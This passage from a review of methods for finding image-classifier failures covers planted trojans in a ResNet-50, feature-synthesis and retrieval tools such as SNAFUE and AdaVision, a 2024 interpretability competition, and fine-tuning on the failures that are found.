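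Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more rigorous test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve faults, or "trojans", in a ResNet-50 by adding a small number of mislabelled images to its training data, then measured whether people could identify the faults from synthesised images. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong label. Planting them lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

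| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Object present in the photograph | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Nine methods each produced 100 images per fault, and participants saw the ten with the best loss. Each method's images went to 100 of the 1,000 participants, and the remaining 100 saw the images from all nine. Participants then picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

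With the best single method, people identified the trigger 49 percent of the time on average. If those who didn't recognise it guessed at random, only about 42 percent recognised it. Versions of the BigGAN patches were among the best methods. All nine methods failed on style triggers. People scored highest when they saw every method's images together, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

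Real audits are harder because the auditor has no list of eight candidates and because, as the researchers point out, planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public who saw ten pictures and could not run experiments.

Heatmaps, which highlight the important parts of an image, did not do well either. The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger, and only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, did so consistently. A synthesis method has a harder task, because it must discover the trigger without any such photograph.

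One of the nine methods, SNAFUE, uses gradients to find real images. It first makes synthetic patches with BigGAN, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations inside the classifier. It tests the closest 300 and keeps the ten that work best. It found, for example, that adding a cat to an image of an envelope makes the network label it a carton, and that adding young children to an image of a tandem bicycle makes the network label it a tricycle.

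SNAFUE also gives some idea of how often a synthetic failure has a natural counterpart. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Either the right objects were missing from the collection, or the synthetic patches worked partly through details that natural objects don't have. Either way, finding a synthetic failure was a poor guide to whether ordinary objects would cause the same mistake.

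Natural patches did better between classes that the network already tends to confuse. About 7 percent of 50,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The figure was 10 percent for patches cut from pictures of the wrong class itself, though the network's answer is less clearly a mistake in those cases.

### Real photographs with a person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, which needs neither a gradient nor a generator. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B. The user marks a few as passes, failures or off-topic. The next query blends the CLIP vector of the description with those of up to three marked images, preferably failures, so the search moves toward photographs that cause errors. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks rank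 likely failures first, and GPT-3 suggests further descriptions.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried both the full system and a version without the adaptive parts, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full system. Twelve people found at least two failure-prone groups with it, compared with one person without it. They found, for example, that the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 tends to label images of kitchen countertops "microwave".

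Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that clusters a classifier's errors on ImageNet and writes a caption for each cluster. If a description identifies a weakness, the classifier should also fail on new photographs that match it. They retrieved 50 new matching photographs for each of 30 descriptions per method. The two Domino figures are for two ways of writing captions.

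| Photographs | ViT-H/14 failure rate | ResNet-50 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino's descriptions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's groups failed two to four times as often as Domino's, although users had tested only the ViT. Domino's figures leave out captions that made no sense or named the wrong object (33 and 62 percent), such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because the researchers chose the five descriptions with the most failures for each class, and one researcher ran the sessions for two of the six classes.

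The generic photographs were much easier to classify than ImageNet's, as were Imagen's baseline images. So retrieval is also biased toward typical pictures, and the 28.5 percent rate applies to the photographs CLIP retrieves, not to any particular use. But because these photographs are real, they support the fourth claim more strongly than generated images alone could.

Domino's caption "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described a group of images clearly and accurately but missed the cause of the ViT's failures, since the ViT failed on only 10 percent of new photographs that fit the caption. An AdaVision user would have seen the ViT pass on such photographs and revised the description.

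### From a gradient to a tested sentence

Newer methods use the gradient to find a change and describe it in words. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up contest in which several of these methods appeared. The network with the twelve known faults also contained four secret ones, each triggered by an everyday object, and contestants could use any method to identify them.

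Two of the five entries identified all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and SNAFUE identified one. One of the entries that identified all four used a generator trained to make patches. It also set a record for helping the public identify the twelve known faults, but styles remained hard to identify.

The other perfect entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), generates no images. It trains a linear map from CLIP's vectors into the classifier's internal activations, which turns any word into a direction inside the classifier. The dot product of that direction with the gradient of a class score measures how sensitive the class is to the word. To find a planted fault automatically, the method ranks words by how much more sensitive the faulty network is to them than a clean one is. Someone auditing a real classifier has no clean copy and would have to judge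 which sensitivities look suspicious. The method came only third in the contest to help the public, so a tool that works well for its developer can be less useful to other people.

FEUD, which identified three of the four objects, makes a patch by gradient descent, uses CLIP to describe it, and gives both the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which draws a clearer version. Its pictures were the most realistic in the contest, but the diffusion model may turn an ambiguous pattern into a convincing object to which the classifier never responded. Another entry, Prototype Generation, placed few constraints on its pixel optimisation to avoid producing images that look sensible but misrepresent what the network has learned.

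*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) tests its descriptions of what the classifier responds to. It starts with counterfactual images for many individual inputs. Vision and language models describe the differences in words and combine them into general hypotheses about the classifier. GIFT then edits images according to each hypothesis and measures the effect on the classifier's answers. Pooling many inputs helps when an input has several equally good counterfactuals. If one edit changes both a person's hair and the background, either could have changed the classifier's answer, but an accidental change is unlikely to recur across many edits.

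Zablocki and colleagues report that this method recovers meaningful classification rules and unexpected biases on artificial scenes, faces and driving scenes. Of the methods here that begin with individual counterfactuals, it provides the best evidence for the third claim, because a description has to predict the effect of a new intervention. That evidence depends on the image edits changing only what they are meant to change. If an editor also ages the face when it adds glasses, an effect of age could be mistaken for an effect of glasses.

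DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues' method for optimising readable prompts, also produces a written report. A language model analyses the images that most strongly activate a class and describes the classifier's decision patterns and biases. The report's claims are hypotheses until someone tests them.

Li and colleagues' agent reaches this stage without gradients. It tests its hypotheses on generated images and revises them, and it can also edit images and look up the photographs with the highest scores. Runs are limited to ten rounds of revision, and most end after two to four.

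The agent reported that two widely used models also rely on context: CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The YOLOv8 result would matter to a carmaker, but the experiment measures a change in score, which may not be large enough to make the detector miss someone. The researchers say that the agent's purpose is to find such dependences, and they leave users to judge whether the dependences do harm.

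The agent has a modest advantage over simpler agents. GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. For strong planted dependences, it chose the agent's description about 60 percent of the time against each of three alternatives, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

### Does retraining on the failures help?

If a search has found a real weakness, training on examples of it should reduce errors on new photographs. Gao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on 600 photographs, 20 for each of AdaVision's 30 descriptions. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 photographs retrieved with generic descriptions of the same six classes.

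| Test photographs | Before | After generic photographs | After AdaVision's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same descriptions, LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Same descriptions, Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting scenes | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Same six classes in five harder test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The repair worked on real photographs, including those from another source, and didn't simply replace one shortcut with another. The contrasting scenes include real microwaves in kitchens, which the network could have started to call bananas after training on bananas on countertops.

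Generic photographs of the same classes, used as a control, produced about half of the improvement on the first two rows and two thirds of it on the harder test sets. The targeted photographs added a further 1.9 points on the harder test sets and about 8 points on the weaknesses themselves.

The evidence for generated failures is weaker. Wiles and colleagues tested their repair only on images from the same generator. Yeo and colleagues' gains on real wildlife photographs are more convincing, although their search used unlabelled photographs from the same cameras.
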